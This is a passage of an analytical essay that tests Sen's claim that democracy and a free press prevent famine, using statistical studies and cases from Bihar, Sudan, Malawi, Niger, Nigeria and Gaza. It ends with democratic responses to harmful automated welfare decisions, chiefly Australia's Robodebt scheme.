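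These responses are small. The average state grew about 218 kilograms of grain per person and distributed about 20. A 10 percent fall in the harvest therefore means about 22 kilograms less per person, and a 2.28 percent rise in distribution replaces less than half a kilogram of that. Most of the bad harvests in the data were nowhere near a famine, and private trade and wages from public works made up some of the loss. Even so, evidence that ration shops distributed somewhat more grain falls well short of showing that newspapers kept people from starving.

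Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the whole effect, while English and Hindi papers made no clear difference. Besley and Burgess explain that regional papers are more likely to cover local disasters and that poor people are more likely to read them. This makes sense for English papers but is less convincing for Hindi ones, which were the local press in Bihar, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh and Rajasthan. Those states were among the ones that distributed the least food, so either the press mattered less there or something else about the other states explains the result. Kerala may strongly influence this result, since it had by far the highest circulation, the fastest growth in circulation, the highest turnout and the closest political competition.

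Circulation could also rise for reasons that affect relief directly, such as better schooling. Besley and Burgess therefore used newspaper ownership as an instrument, a factor that changes circulation but should not affect relief in any other way. Papers owned by political parties sold fewer copies, presumably because readers trusted them less. This method roughly tripled the estimated effect of newspapers on food distribution. Besley and Burgess attribute the increase to errors in the circulation figures, which would have hidden part of the effect before. But a state where parties own many of the newspapers probably differs in its politics too, and that could change how it handles a drought.

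States distributed about 15 percent more food in election years and the years just before them, whether or not the harvest had failed. They responded more strongly to bad harvests and floods where the main parties were more evenly matched, though the result for floods is weak. States with higher turnout also responded more strongly to floods, but not clearly to bad harvests. A state's income made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that richer states help more.

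The study supports Sen's mechanism better than it supports his conclusion. It measures relief, not deaths, and it covers only states within one democracy, so it cannot show what would have happened under a dictator.

### Counting famines in Africa

The World Peace Foundation, a research organization affiliated with Tufts University, reports 22 famines and severe food emergencies in Africa since independence. The count uses the classification of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that rates countries' political systems each year. Thirteen happened in closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections, and eight in electoral autocracies, which hold unfair ones. One happened in an electoral democracy, where elections are competitive but other institutions are weaker. That was Nigeria in 2016, during the Boko Haram insurgency. None happened in a liberal democracy, which also has strong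 courts and civil liberties.

The foundation describes this as a perfect record for liberal democracies. But Africa has had very few of them, and a rare kind of government would escape most famines even if it gave no protection. The foundation's data cover about 2,500 country-years (one country in one year). If 3 percent of these, or 75, were liberal democratic, and the 22 famines were scattered at random over all 2,500, the chance that none fell in a liberal democracy would be 0.97 to the power 22, or about 51 percent.

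The foundation reports how many famines occurred under each kind of government but not how many country-years each kind accounts for, so the calculation has to cover a range of possible shares.

| Share of country-years under this kind of government | Chance of no famines out of 22 | Chance of one or none out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 51% | 86% |
| 5% | 32% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% |
| 15% | 3% | 14% |
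| 20% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The absence of famine in liberal democracies would be surprising only if they made up about 13 percent or more of the total. They very probably made up less, since few African countries besides Botswana, Mauritius and Cape Verde have come close to qualifying as liberal democracies for long. The absence of famine is therefore almost no evidence that liberal democracy prevents it.

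Combining the two kinds of democracy gives a better test, because there are more country-years and still only one famine. Before 1990 only a handful of African governments faced competitive elections, and since then perhaps a fifth have, so democracies account for roughly 10 to 20 percent of the country-years. By chance alone, they would have had one famine or none 34 percent of the time at the low estimate and 5 percent at the high one. This is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than "21 out of 22" sounds. It is weaker still because the calculation treats each famine as independent, whereas countries such as Sudan and Ethiopia have had several, often during the same long wars.

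### Famines and freedom of expression

In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), Alex de Waal, who leads the foundation's research on mass starvation, plotted famines against V-Dem's score for freedom of expression, which runs from 0 to 1. This comparison directly addresses Sen's claim about a free press and avoids dividing countries into democracies and dictatorships.

The largest famines in de Waal's comparison of selected countries, including those in China, North Korea and Bangladesh, happened where people had little freedom to speak. Only one famine at a freedom of expression score of 0.5 or above, in southern Sudan in 1988, killed 100,000 people or more. De Waal also found that very few famines struck countries that scored above the average for their region. This is a better test than counting famines in liberal democracies, because roughly half of all country-years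 should be above average. If freedom of expression made no difference, many famines should have happened in those country-years.

De Waal gives three reasons for the exceptions. Most were small, some of the governments were too weak to act, and some of the victims belonged to minorities with little political influence. These explanations are sensible, but he chose them after seeing the exceptions, and it would be hard to find a case that fits none of the three. The graphs also do not separate the effects of censorship from those of war. Governments at war often censor the press and block food, so war could cause both the censorship and the famine. De Waal adds that officials in almost every country at risk try to stop or manipulate the collection of data on hunger. This may hide some famines in countries with censorship, so the link between censorship and famine may be stronger than it looks.

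The famine in southern Sudan probably refutes Sen's claim in its strict form. An estimated 250,000 people died in 1988 under an elected parliamentary government, in an independent country with a fairly free press, while the army fought rebels in the south. Sen could reply that Sudan's democracy was not functioning, but V-Dem rates the country on the freer side, and its scores do not depend on whether a country had a famine.

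India shows how much the answer depends on the definition of famine. Sen cites India in 1973 as a poor democracy that prevented one, but the foundation lists the same drought, in the state of Maharashtra, as a famine. De Waal suggests that it struck as India was sliding into the Emergency, although Indira Gandhi did not suspend press freedom until June 1975. Maharashtra employed millions of people on public works, and researchers disagree about whether deaths rose much. The relief effort probably prevented a large famine but not every death, which fits Sen's claim about "substantial" famines. He can then fairly claim that democracies rarely have large famines, but not that they always prevent famine deaths.

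### How often and how deadly

In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2007) studied small and large famines in 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. They found 35 deadly famines, nine of them in democracies. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic, so we would expect about 11 of the famines to be in democracies if democracy made no difference. Chance alone would produce nine or fewer about a quarter of the time. By this measure, democracies had deadly famines almost as often as other countries did.

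The famines in democracies killed an average of 43,000 people, compared with 82,000 in autocracies. But Sudan in 1988 accounts for well over half of the deaths in democracies, and Bangladesh in 1974, with an estimated 1.5 million deaths, accounts for about 70 percent of those in autocracies. Without these two famines, the averages are roughly 17,000 and 25,000.

Plümper and Neumayer also estimated the effect of democracy while allowing for income, civil war, population, food aid and other influences. Each step up their 7-point scale of political rights cut the predicted number of deaths by about half. The effect was less certain when they used a different measure of democracy, and it disappeared in one version of the calculation. To check whether errors in the death tolls could explain their results, they altered some of the tolls at random a thousand times, and the estimates barely changed.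 This test would not detect a bias in one direction, such as dictators reporting too few deaths.

Olivier Rubin, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, found no systematic correlation between democracy and famine across countries. The two results are compatible if democracies have famines about as often as other countries but lose fewer people. A small difference in how often famines happen would be hard to detect with only 35 cases, most of which killed fewer than a thousand people.

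Rubin also argues that Sen's reasoning is one-sided. Kofmel (2009), in *Olivier Rubin refutes the merits of democracy in famine protection*, quotes him as saying that showing elections give politicians a reason to help does not rule out a stronger mechanism under a dictator. Elected politicians may trade relief for votes on other matters, send it to their own supporters, or blame one another while people go hungry, and a dictator can move food without negotiating. Kofmel reviewed the article for the journal and clearly sympathizes with it. Rubin is right that dictators can act faster, but speed helps only when rulers want to help, as China's grain collections in 1959 showed.

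### Wealth, peace, markets and aid

Democracies are richer on average than dictatorships, and wealth might also prevent famine. No rich country has had a peacetime famine in recent decades, so most democracies provide no test of Sen's claim. Plümper and Neumayer estimate that about $126 more in yearly income per person reduced predicted famine deaths as much as one step up the political-rights scale. In the poorest countries, modest economic growth could therefore save as many lives as a big political reform. Wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because democracy still had an effect after Plümper and Neumayer controlled for income, and India and Botswana avoided large famines while they were poor.

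Peace may matter more than elections or a free press. Seventeen of the 22 African famines happened during conflicts. Plümper and Neumayer rated civil wars on a scale from 0 to 3, and each one-point increase multiplied predicted famine deaths by more than four. If democracies have fewer civil wars, they would have fewer famines even without newspapers that report hunger. Sen's argument about droughts and elections best fits the other five famines, which happened in peacetime. All five were under autocracies, but if democracies made up 15 percent of the country-years, that would happen by chance 44 percent of the time.

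India's history also suggests that markets and transport deserve some of the credit. The World Peace Foundation's list has no Indian famine between 1906 and 1943, when the country was under colonial rule, although Sen wrote that its famines "disappeared suddenly" when it became a democracy. According to research by Burgess and the economist Dave Donaldson that Pseudoerasmus cites, a lack of rain often caused famine between 1860 and 1920 in districts without a railway. This effect almost disappeared once the railway reached a district, because traders could bring in grain from places with a surplus. After 1880 the colonial government also had written famine codes that listed warning signs for officials and explained how to organize relief.

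By 1947, India was already much less vulnerable to famine than it had been in the 1870s. But the railways and famine codes did not prevent famine in Bengal in 1943, because officials restricted the grain trade and did not declare a famine under the code. Democracy may have helped mainly by making sure that governments used the protections they already had. Ó Gráda, quoted in *Democracies and Famines*, suggests that democracy could also work partly through markets, since good government might lead to more competitive food markets and better-directed relief.

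Foreign food aid makes the comparison harder, because another country's government may be paying for the relief. Plümper and Neumayer found that when a famine affected a large share of the population, aid reduced deaths in both democracies and autocracies, but the effect was about four times as strong in democracies. Autocrats were more likely to divert the food to their supporters. Food Manufacturing's *Hunger Rises as Food Aid Falls* reports that food insecurity rose in autocracies after sharp cuts in aid. Malawi had an elected government and a free press during its 2002 famine, which Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, blames on worsening relations with donors.

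Some researchers think regime type is the wrong thing to measure. Sutter (2011), in *State Legitimacy and Famines in Sub-Saharan Africa*, instead examines state legitimacy, meaning how deeply a country's political history has rooted the state in its society. A government that grew out of local institutions may reach hungry villages more easily, whether or not it holds elections.

Plümper and Neumayer's estimates also predict many deaths in democracies that receive no food aid. They argue that relief can lose a government votes because other voters pay for it through higher taxes or food prices. When a famine affects much of the country, an elected government would lose too many votes by ignoring it. When it affects a small group, the government may lose more votes by helping than by doing nothing, even if every newspaper has reported the hunger.

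## Which harms do elections and a free press fail to stop?

Elected governments have sometimes let people go hungry in this way. Elections and a free press are most likely to fail people who have little political influence, whose government lacks the means to help, who have no vote in choosing the government that harms them, or whose suffering builds slowly or never changes.

### Bihar

A drought ruined the 1966 harvest in Bihar, a poor state in northern India with about 50 million people. Nine of its 17 districts produced less than half their normal output. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), list Bihar among the famines that threatened India but "did not materialize", largely because of public intervention.

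*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) argues that Bihar had a famine despite India's elections and free press, using Sen's own definition of famine as a sudden collapse in food consumption. One survey found that average intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200 between 1966 and 1967. In the worst-hit areas, farmers with land ate 1,840 calories a day and labourers 1,210. Registered deaths in 1967 were 34 percent higher than in 1968.

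Plümper and Neumayer put Bihar's excess deaths between 50,000 and 175,000, but these are separate estimates for 1966 and 1967, based on one extra death per thousand people in the first year and 3.5 in the second. Together they come to about 225,000, which is under half a percent of Bihar's population, whereas the Great Leap famine killed between 4 and 5 percent of China's. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna think the death registers are too poor to prove or rule out such a toll. They trust the figures for infant deaths more, and these rose most in the districts with the worst drought. Drèze was more cautious when he wrote about Bihar without Sen, and found "precious little evidence" for the claim that nobody had starved.

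The Congress party ran both the national government and Bihar's state government, but ministers in Delhi thought the state's leaders incompetent and at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was. The state government would not declare a famine before the election of February 1967. Congress lost the state, and the new government declared a famine on 20 April. The election had therefore given ministers a reason to hide the famine, and people had been hungry for months by the time voters could remove them. Newspapers covered the crisis heavily, but Myhrvold-Hanssen cites complaints that they treated it as a political drama and that Bihar's own papers accepted the official explanation of a simple crop failure.

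While Bihar went hungry, other parts of India had more food. The government banned private trade in grain between states, and in August 1967 rice cost 288 rupees per hundred kilograms in Bihar but less than 90 in Punjab. Drèze thought moving grain within the country could have done a great deal of good. Instead, Bihar received about 2.5 million tons of grain, half of what it had asked for, most of it from the United States.

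### When doing nothing wins votes

In Plümper and Neumayer's model, an elected government may withhold relief from the hungry because providing it loses votes among the people who have to pay for it. Withholding it also loses votes, from the hungry and from others who care what happens to them, so the government compares the two losses.

In a hypothetical country, every voter supports the government, and a famine threatens 3 percent of them. If the government ignores the famine, it will lose all of those voters and, out of sympathy, 2 percent of the rest, for a total of about 5 percent of the vote. If relief would raise taxes and food prices enough to drive away 6 percent of the unaffected voters, the government would lose almost 6 percent of the vote by helping, so it does nothing. If the famine threatens 20 percent of voters instead, the government would lose nearly 22 percent by ignoring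 it, so it will help even if relief drives away 15 percent of the others.

For the smaller famine, a newspaper campaign can make relief the better choice. If it raises the share of sympathetic outsiders from 2 to 5 percent, ignoring the famine loses the government almost 8 percent of the vote. Free food from abroad also changes the result, because it removes most of the cost of helping. In the model, Sen is right whenever the victims are numerous or enough other people care about them.

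Dictators face a similar choice but need the support of far fewer people. Plümper and Neumayer expect a dictator to protect a small elite from losses and leave everyone else hungry. In North Korea in the late 1990s, much of the foreign food aid went to officials and the army, and the government cut off whole regions it considered unimportant. By one of the lower estimates, 600,000 people died in a population of 22 million. An elected government that decides to act has too many supporters in a hungry district to help them one by one, so it is more likely to feed everyone there.

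The model is plausible, but nobody has counted the votes it relies on. Plümper and Neumayer's statistics show that food aid saves more lives in democracies, as the model predicts, but not that any government weighed votes this way. Bihar fits the model only in part. It had about a tenth of India's population, which is a lot of voters to ignore, but the labourers who went hungriest had less influence than the landowners. The ban on trade between states fits better, because lifting it would have fed Bihar but raised prices for people who bought their grain in Punjab.

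### Victims on the wrong side of a war

A government may lose nothing by letting people starve if it is fighting rebels from their region and voters elsewhere support the war. Sending food would win it few votes, and Plümper and Neumayer add that it may even gain from withholding food.

The famine in southern Sudan in the late 1980s was such a case. War had prevented voting in many southern constituencies in the 1986 election, and Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly and that the press largely ignored them. The elected government armed militias from neighbouring herding groups, who raided Dinka villages and stole their cattle. David Keen, who wrote a book about the famine, found that some people profited from it, including traders who bought the victims' cattle cheaply and sold them grain at high prices. A large relief operation began only in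 1989, under pressure from foreign donors and after most of the deaths. Plümper and Neumayer say their theory does not explain why a government would create a famine, and the Sudanese government came close to doing so.

Sudan had free newspapers, but northerners owned them and were their intended readers. Myhrvold-Hanssen cites the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who argues that what matters is whose views the press expresses. Press freedom protects people only if journalists can reach them and readers care about them.

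Journalists could hardly reach the victims in north-eastern Nigeria. The army retook the town of Bama from the Islamist group Boko Haram in 2015 and held thousands of displaced people in a camp there. The roads were too dangerous for people to trade or farm. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières reached the camp in June 2016 and counted 1,233 graves dug nearby in the past year. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network later concluded that a famine had probably occurred and had killed at least 2,000 people in the Bama area between January and September 2016. That December, President Muhammadu Buhari's office accused aid agencies of exaggerating the hunger to raise money.

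The famine probably did Buhari very little political harm. Borno, the state that includes Bama, had given him more than 90 percent of its vote in 2015, and in Besley and Burgess's model a politician who is sure of winning a place gains nothing by helping it. The victims were also a tiny share of Nigeria's roughly 185 million people. Relief increased once aid workers described what they had seen, so publicity worked in Nigeria as soon as somebody could provide it.

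### Malawi and Niger

Some governments want to prevent a famine and cannot. In a blog post, *Sen on famines and democracy*, Daniel (2005) roughly calculates how little prevention should cost. The people at risk are usually the poorest tenth of the population, who may consume only 3 percent of national income, so a government could restore what they have lost with about 1.5 percent. In Malawi in 2001, that would have been about $30 million in an economy of roughly $2 billion. But the government depended on foreign aid for more than 40 percent of its budget, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) alone was withholding $47 million because of government overspending.

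Floods cut Malawi's maize harvest by about 30 percent in early 2001. Rubin reports that the agriculture minister called a meeting with donors that August to warn them and ask for food, and that a former deputy minister worried openly about what voters would do in 2004 if the government handled the crisis badly. So the government had the electoral incentive that Sen describes.

The IMF, the World Bank and the European Union urged Malawi to sell part of its grain reserve to repay debt and keep about 60,000 tons for emergencies, but by the summer of 2001 the reserve was empty. Donors then delayed help, partly because they wanted to know where the grain had gone. The European Union suspended $13 million and took back another $7 million, the United States sent $6 million elsewhere, and Denmark suspended a four-year programme worth $87 million.

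Bad information made the delay worse. As late as January 2002, FEWS NET reported that Malawi had enough food overall and that the maize shortage mattered mainly because Malawians preferred maize. Stephen Devereux and Zoltan Tiba traced this error to inflated estimates of the cassava crop, which the government and the American aid agency had both promoted and wanted to succeed. Cassava prices were climbing almost as fast as maize prices, which would not have happened if cassava had been plentiful. Although Malawi was a democracy, officials had again reported the harvest that their superiors hoped for.

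Estimates of the deaths vary by a factor of more than a hundred. Devereux once estimated 300 to 500 excess deaths, and an earlier report of his suggested 1,000 to 3,000. He and Tiba later extrapolated from local surveys to estimate 46,000 to 85,000 hunger-related deaths, some of which would have happened in an ordinary year. Rubin concludes that thousands died.

Rubin's best evidence that donors were decisive comes from 1992, when Malawi was still a dictatorship. The maize harvest fell by about 60 percent, twice as far as in 2001, and grain reserves were low, but no famine followed. Malawi imported 347,000 tons of maize that year, compared with 10,000 in 2002, and received 234,000 tons of grain as food aid, compared with 48,000. In 2002 Malawians could vote out their government, but not the officials in Washington and Brussels who controlled much of its money.

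World Peace Foundation researcher Alex de Waal classes Malawi as a government without the capacity to act. That is true of its finances but less true of its grain reserve, so the classification lets the government off too lightly. Politically connected people allegedly bought grain from the reserve and sold it at a huge profit once prices had risen, which a free press and courts are supposed to prevent. The president eventually replaced the minister responsible, and the anti-corruption bureau opened investigations, but by then people had died.

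Niger in 2005 was even poorer, but its government had less excuse. President Mamadou Tandja, who had won re-election only months earlier, denied that there was a famine and told the BBC that his people looked "well-fed". His government sold grain at reduced prices instead of giving it away, and the poorest families could not afford it. Donors agreed to this policy because they feared that free food would put traders out of business. When crowds in the capital protested against a new tax on basic goods earlier that year, the government backed down within weeks. But villagers and herders far from the capital did not get free food on a large scale until that summer, after television pictures of starving children had reached Europe.

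### Gaza

The people of Gaza cannot vote in Israel, which controls most of what enters the territory, and they last voted for a legislature of their own in 2006. Beginning in March 2025, during its war with Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, Israel stopped all food deliveries for about eleven weeks. It said it wanted to pressure Hamas to release hostages. It also kept foreign journalists out, except on trips with its army.

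The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, aid organizations and others, decides whether a food crisis counts as a famine. For a famine, at least a fifth of households must face an extreme lack of food, acute malnutrition among children must pass a set level, and hunger and related disease must kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day. On 22 August 2025 the IPC found a famine in and around Gaza City and said more than half a million people across Gaza were in famine conditions.

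Israel rejected the finding, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called it an outright lie. Israeli officials objected that the IPC had measured malnutrition by children's upper-arm size, which has a threshold of 15 percent of children, instead of weight for height, which has a threshold of 30 percent. They also said it had chosen its data selectively and that recorded deaths were far too low for a famine. The IPC answered that its rules normally allow the arm measurement and that it had used it in earlier famines.

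Israel's point about deaths has some merit, because hospitals recorded far fewer deaths from malnutrition than the roughly 200 a day needed to meet the IPC's threshold in an area of about a million people. The IPC's reviewers judged that the true rate had passed the threshold, since the system for recording deaths had broken down and many people were dying at home. Their judgment is reasonable but harder to check than the evidence on malnourished children. In December 2025, two months after a ceasefire let in more food, the IPC no longer found famine anywhere in Gaza, but it said about 1.6 million people still faced crisis levels of hunger or worse.

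Israel has competitive elections and an independent press, but Sen's claim covers only famines inside a democratic country. Much like Britain's colonial subjects in Kenya, Gaza's residents lived under the power of a government that answered to other people. De Waal counts Gaza among the famines that struck a "targeted minority", but unlike Gaza's residents, an oppressed minority inside a democracy can usually vote in its elections.

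The limited pressure on Israel's government came largely from abroad. In July 2025, photographs of emaciated children appeared around the world, and Britain, France and more than twenty other countries condemned Israel's restrictions on aid. On 27 July Israel began daily pauses in the fighting and allowed more aid in. As in Bengal in 1943, the government acted because the news reached people whose good opinion the government needed, few of whom were victims.

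### Could any famine prove Sen wrong?

Daniel suspects that the word "functioning" makes Sen's claim impossible to refute. *Development as Freedom* lists Zimbabwe as a functioning democracy, though Robert Mugabe's party had dominated the country for well over a decade when the book appeared. If Zimbabwe counts, Daniel argues, it is hard to say what does not, and he calls the claim "cunningly constructed so as to have no counterexamples". A reader replied that Sen elsewhere requires competition between several parties and so had probably just got his facts about Zimbabwe wrong, which seems more likely than deliberate evasion.

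Sen's best reply is that he gives a mechanism whose parts anyone can check for before a famine starts. The people at risk must be able to vote, opposition parties must compete for their votes, newspapers must be able to report from where they live, and the government must control the territory and the money. Regardless of how many people died, Southern Sudan fails these tests because much of it could not vote, Gaza because none of it could, and Malawi, partly, because donors held the money.

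Bihar passes every test, which makes it the most serious counterexample, and it would refute Sen's claim if he had not limited it to "substantial" famines. He can fairly argue that Bihar's famine was not substantial. Even the highest estimate of its death rate is about a tenth of the Great Leap famine's, and the new state government took relief seriously within weeks of winning office.

The reply preserves Sen's claim but excludes the people most likely to face a famine today, namely minorities in war zones, people under occupation and citizens of very weak states. Daniel suggests a less striking version, that there is no excuse for a famine under a government that cares about its population and controls its territory. Elections are one way to make a government care, but he thinks there are others, and cites Kenya, which he says prevented famine well through long periods without democracy.

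### Hunger that is not news

Sen never claimed that democracy ends ordinary hunger, and he has sharply criticized India's record on it. Drèze and Sen compared normal death rates in 1986, which were 12 per thousand people in India and 7 in China. At China's rate, India's population of 781 million would have had about 3.9 million fewer deaths a year. If the Great Leap famine killed about 30 million people, India had as many excess deaths every eight years without a famine. It took about four years to match the lowest serious estimate of the famine's toll, 16.5 million, and between eleven and twelve to match the highest, 45 million.

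China had spent heavily on rural clinics, vaccination and basic education, and an elected government could do the same. The Indian state of Kerala did, under the same constitution and press laws as the rest of India. In 1981 its life expectancy was 67.6 years for women and 63.5 for men, compared with about 52 for India as a whole. Myhrvold-Hanssen credits land reform, schooling and widespread literacy. The comparison between China and India therefore does not show that dictatorship is good for people's health. An elected Indian government could have saved those 3.9 million people a year, but elections and a free press did not force it to.

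*Republic Hunger*, a polemic against the usual account of China's famine, uses a similar comparison for the opposite purpose. It points out that China's official death rate at the height of the famine, 25.4 per thousand in 1960, was hardly above India's ordinary rate, and argues that the figure of 30 million deaths has no scholarly basis. But China's rate had more than doubled from about 11 per thousand just before the famine, and the official count probably missed many deaths. The comparison is better evidence of how high India's death rate was in an ordinary year.

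Newspapers mostly report what has changed, so they have nothing new to report when a death rate stays the same from year to year. Myhrvold-Hanssen makes this point about static situations and quotes the editor N. Ram, who found Indian coverage of everyday hunger "low-key" or "tame" compared with coverage of droughts. Everyday hunger is also harder to fix than famine and harder to blame on anyone. A government can end a famine by moving grain and paying wages for a season. Reducing chronic hunger takes clinics, schools, clean water and better-paid work over decades, and no single minister is responsible for all of these.

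Money and food alone have not ended undernourishment in India. The country's ration shops handed out 31.6 million tonnes of rice and wheat in 2006–07 (United Nations, 2008), yet in a national survey of 2019–21 more than a third of children under five were too short for their age, a sign of long-term undernourishment. The government has also disputed unwelcome measurements. It dismissed a survey of 3,000 households, which used eight questions about whether they had enough to eat (The India Forum, 2022). A well-chosen sample of 3,000 can give a good national average for a country of any size, so the number of households was a weak objection.

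Campaigners in India have learned to work with what newspapers will print. Guernica quotes Sylvia Karpagam, a public health doctor, who says that officials try to deny starvation deaths while civil society tries to prove them. A proven starvation death is easier to report than a million underweight children because it is a single event with a name, a place and a responsible official. In 2001, people were going hungry in Rajasthan while government warehouses held huge stocks of grain, and activists took the case to the Supreme Court. Its orders led states to provide cooked school lunches, and in 2013 parliament gave about two-thirds of the population a legal right to cheap grain. An interview in India Together credits this Right to Food campaign with helping to shift media attention from starvation deaths to chronic hunger.

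India's death rate had fallen to about 6 per thousand by 2020, below China's. This improvement happened under democracy, but it took more than thirty years.

### Paying for relief but not for prevention

Voters in rich countries also overlook harm that has not happened yet. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They tested whether the president's party gained votes where the federal government had spent money on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, or on preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself across elections and controlled for nationwide changes.

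Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes.

Preparedness was the better use of the money. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending reduced disaster damage by about 0.1 percent over the next four-year period, so each dollar prevented about $7 of damage. The $7 estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. Counting later years as well, Healy and Malhotra put the benefit at about $15. At that rate, $27,000 of preparedness spending would have won no votes but prevented about $400,000 of damage.

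Politicians appear to have responded to this. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53.

Whether voters reward disaster spending seems to depend on who receives the money. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, who notice a cheque more readily than a flood that did not reach their house. Relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris, did no better than preparedness. Impatience does not explain this pattern very well, because voters did not reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term.

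Later studies suggest that voters would value preparedness if they knew more about it. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research which found that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they lack experience with disasters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports research that contradicts what legislators usually believe about their voters. These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. People can tell a researcher that they support flood defences and still not think of them when they vote, because nothing has happened to remind them.

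### Which harms get corrected?

Democratic feedback works best on harms that are sudden, visible, attributable and suffered by voters. Newspapers can report a sudden harm as news, and if the harm is visible, people who are not victims can learn about it and sympathize. Voters need to know whom to blame before they can punish anyone, and the punishment is heavier when the victims can vote. The table applies these four conditions to cases from this section and earlier ones.

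| Harm | Sudden? | Visible to voters? | Clear whom to blame? | Suffered by voters? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's sterilization drive, 1976–77 | Yes | Once censorship eased | Yes | Yes | Ended within weeks once an election was due |
| Bihar, 1966–67 | Yes | Yes | Partly, because of the drought | Yes, mainly poor labourers | Late relief, mostly with foreign grain |
| Southern Sudan, 1988 | Yes | Barely | Partly | Few could vote | Large-scale relief only in 1989 |
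| Malawi, 2002 | Yes | Late | No, because ministers and donors shared the blame | Yes | Late relief |
| Gaza, 2025 | Yes | More abroad than in Israel | Disputed | No | More food after foreign pressure and a ceasefire |
| India's ordinary excess deaths | No | Barely | No | Yes | Fell over decades |
| Lack of disaster preparedness in the United States | No | Only after a disaster | Rarely | Yes | Spending stayed low |
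| Cross Bronx Expressway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 1,500 families | New York built it anyway |

The last row shows that a harm can meet all four conditions and still happen. The families in East Tremont were too few to frighten the mayor, and many other New Yorkers expected to benefit from the road. India's dams raise the same problem on a larger scale. Feedback corrects harm to a minority only when other voters take the minority's side or a court protects it. In Narmada and East Tremont, neither happened enough to stop the harm.

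Democracies do sometimes correct slow harms, often after those harms cause a sudden crisis. Coal smoke had killed Londoners every winter for generations, and reformers had complained about it for most of that time. In December 1952 a thick smog settled on the city for five days and killed at least 4,000 people. The government at first resisted new legislation, but newspapers and MPs kept pressing for it, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956.

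## How quickly have democracies corrected harmful automated decisions?

Governments have used software to decide who must repay a welfare benefit, who has committed fraud and what grade a student deserves. These systems are the closest existing test of how democratic feedback handles AI-mediated optimization, because each optimized a number and harmed thousands of people in a country with elections, courts and a free press. Australia, the Netherlands, the US state of Michigan and England all eventually abandoned the harmful method. England did so in four days, while the Netherlands took about ten years.

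### Robodebt

In its 2015 budget, Australia's government promised to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering welfare overpayments. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the main findings of the public inquiry into the scheme that followed, which became known as Robodebt. Welfare officers had long compared the incomes people declared with those their employers reported to the tax office, and they checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. Under Robodebt, the government planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past years, online and with as few staff as possible.

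By law, benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but employers reported a total for a longer period, often the whole year. Unless the person supplied better evidence, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. The software divides her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully declared no income. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it to A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. With the scheme's 10 percent penalty, she is told to repay A$6,435, although she was entitled to all the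 benefits she received.

Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time jobs seldom have such steady earnings, and that averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

People could correct the figures, but they might need payslips from five years earlier, and the welfare agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Many letters went to old addresses. The agency deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. In pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017 the agency had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

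Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that an official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. About four months later, in January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of stories about false debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. Ministers responded by attacking the critics. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the scheme's debts were accurate. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission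 later found that a second official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

The tribunal that hears welfare appeals overturned some debts because averaging could not prove them. Its decisions were not public, so the agency recalculated those debts and kept using averaging for everyone else. In August 2018 a law firm sent the government draft advice that the method was unlawful, but nobody acted on it.

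Two women finally challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019, with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The agency tried to end the first case by reducing the debt to zero before a judge could rule, but also asked the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, for an opinion. He advised in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped using the method in November 2019 and settled the second case.

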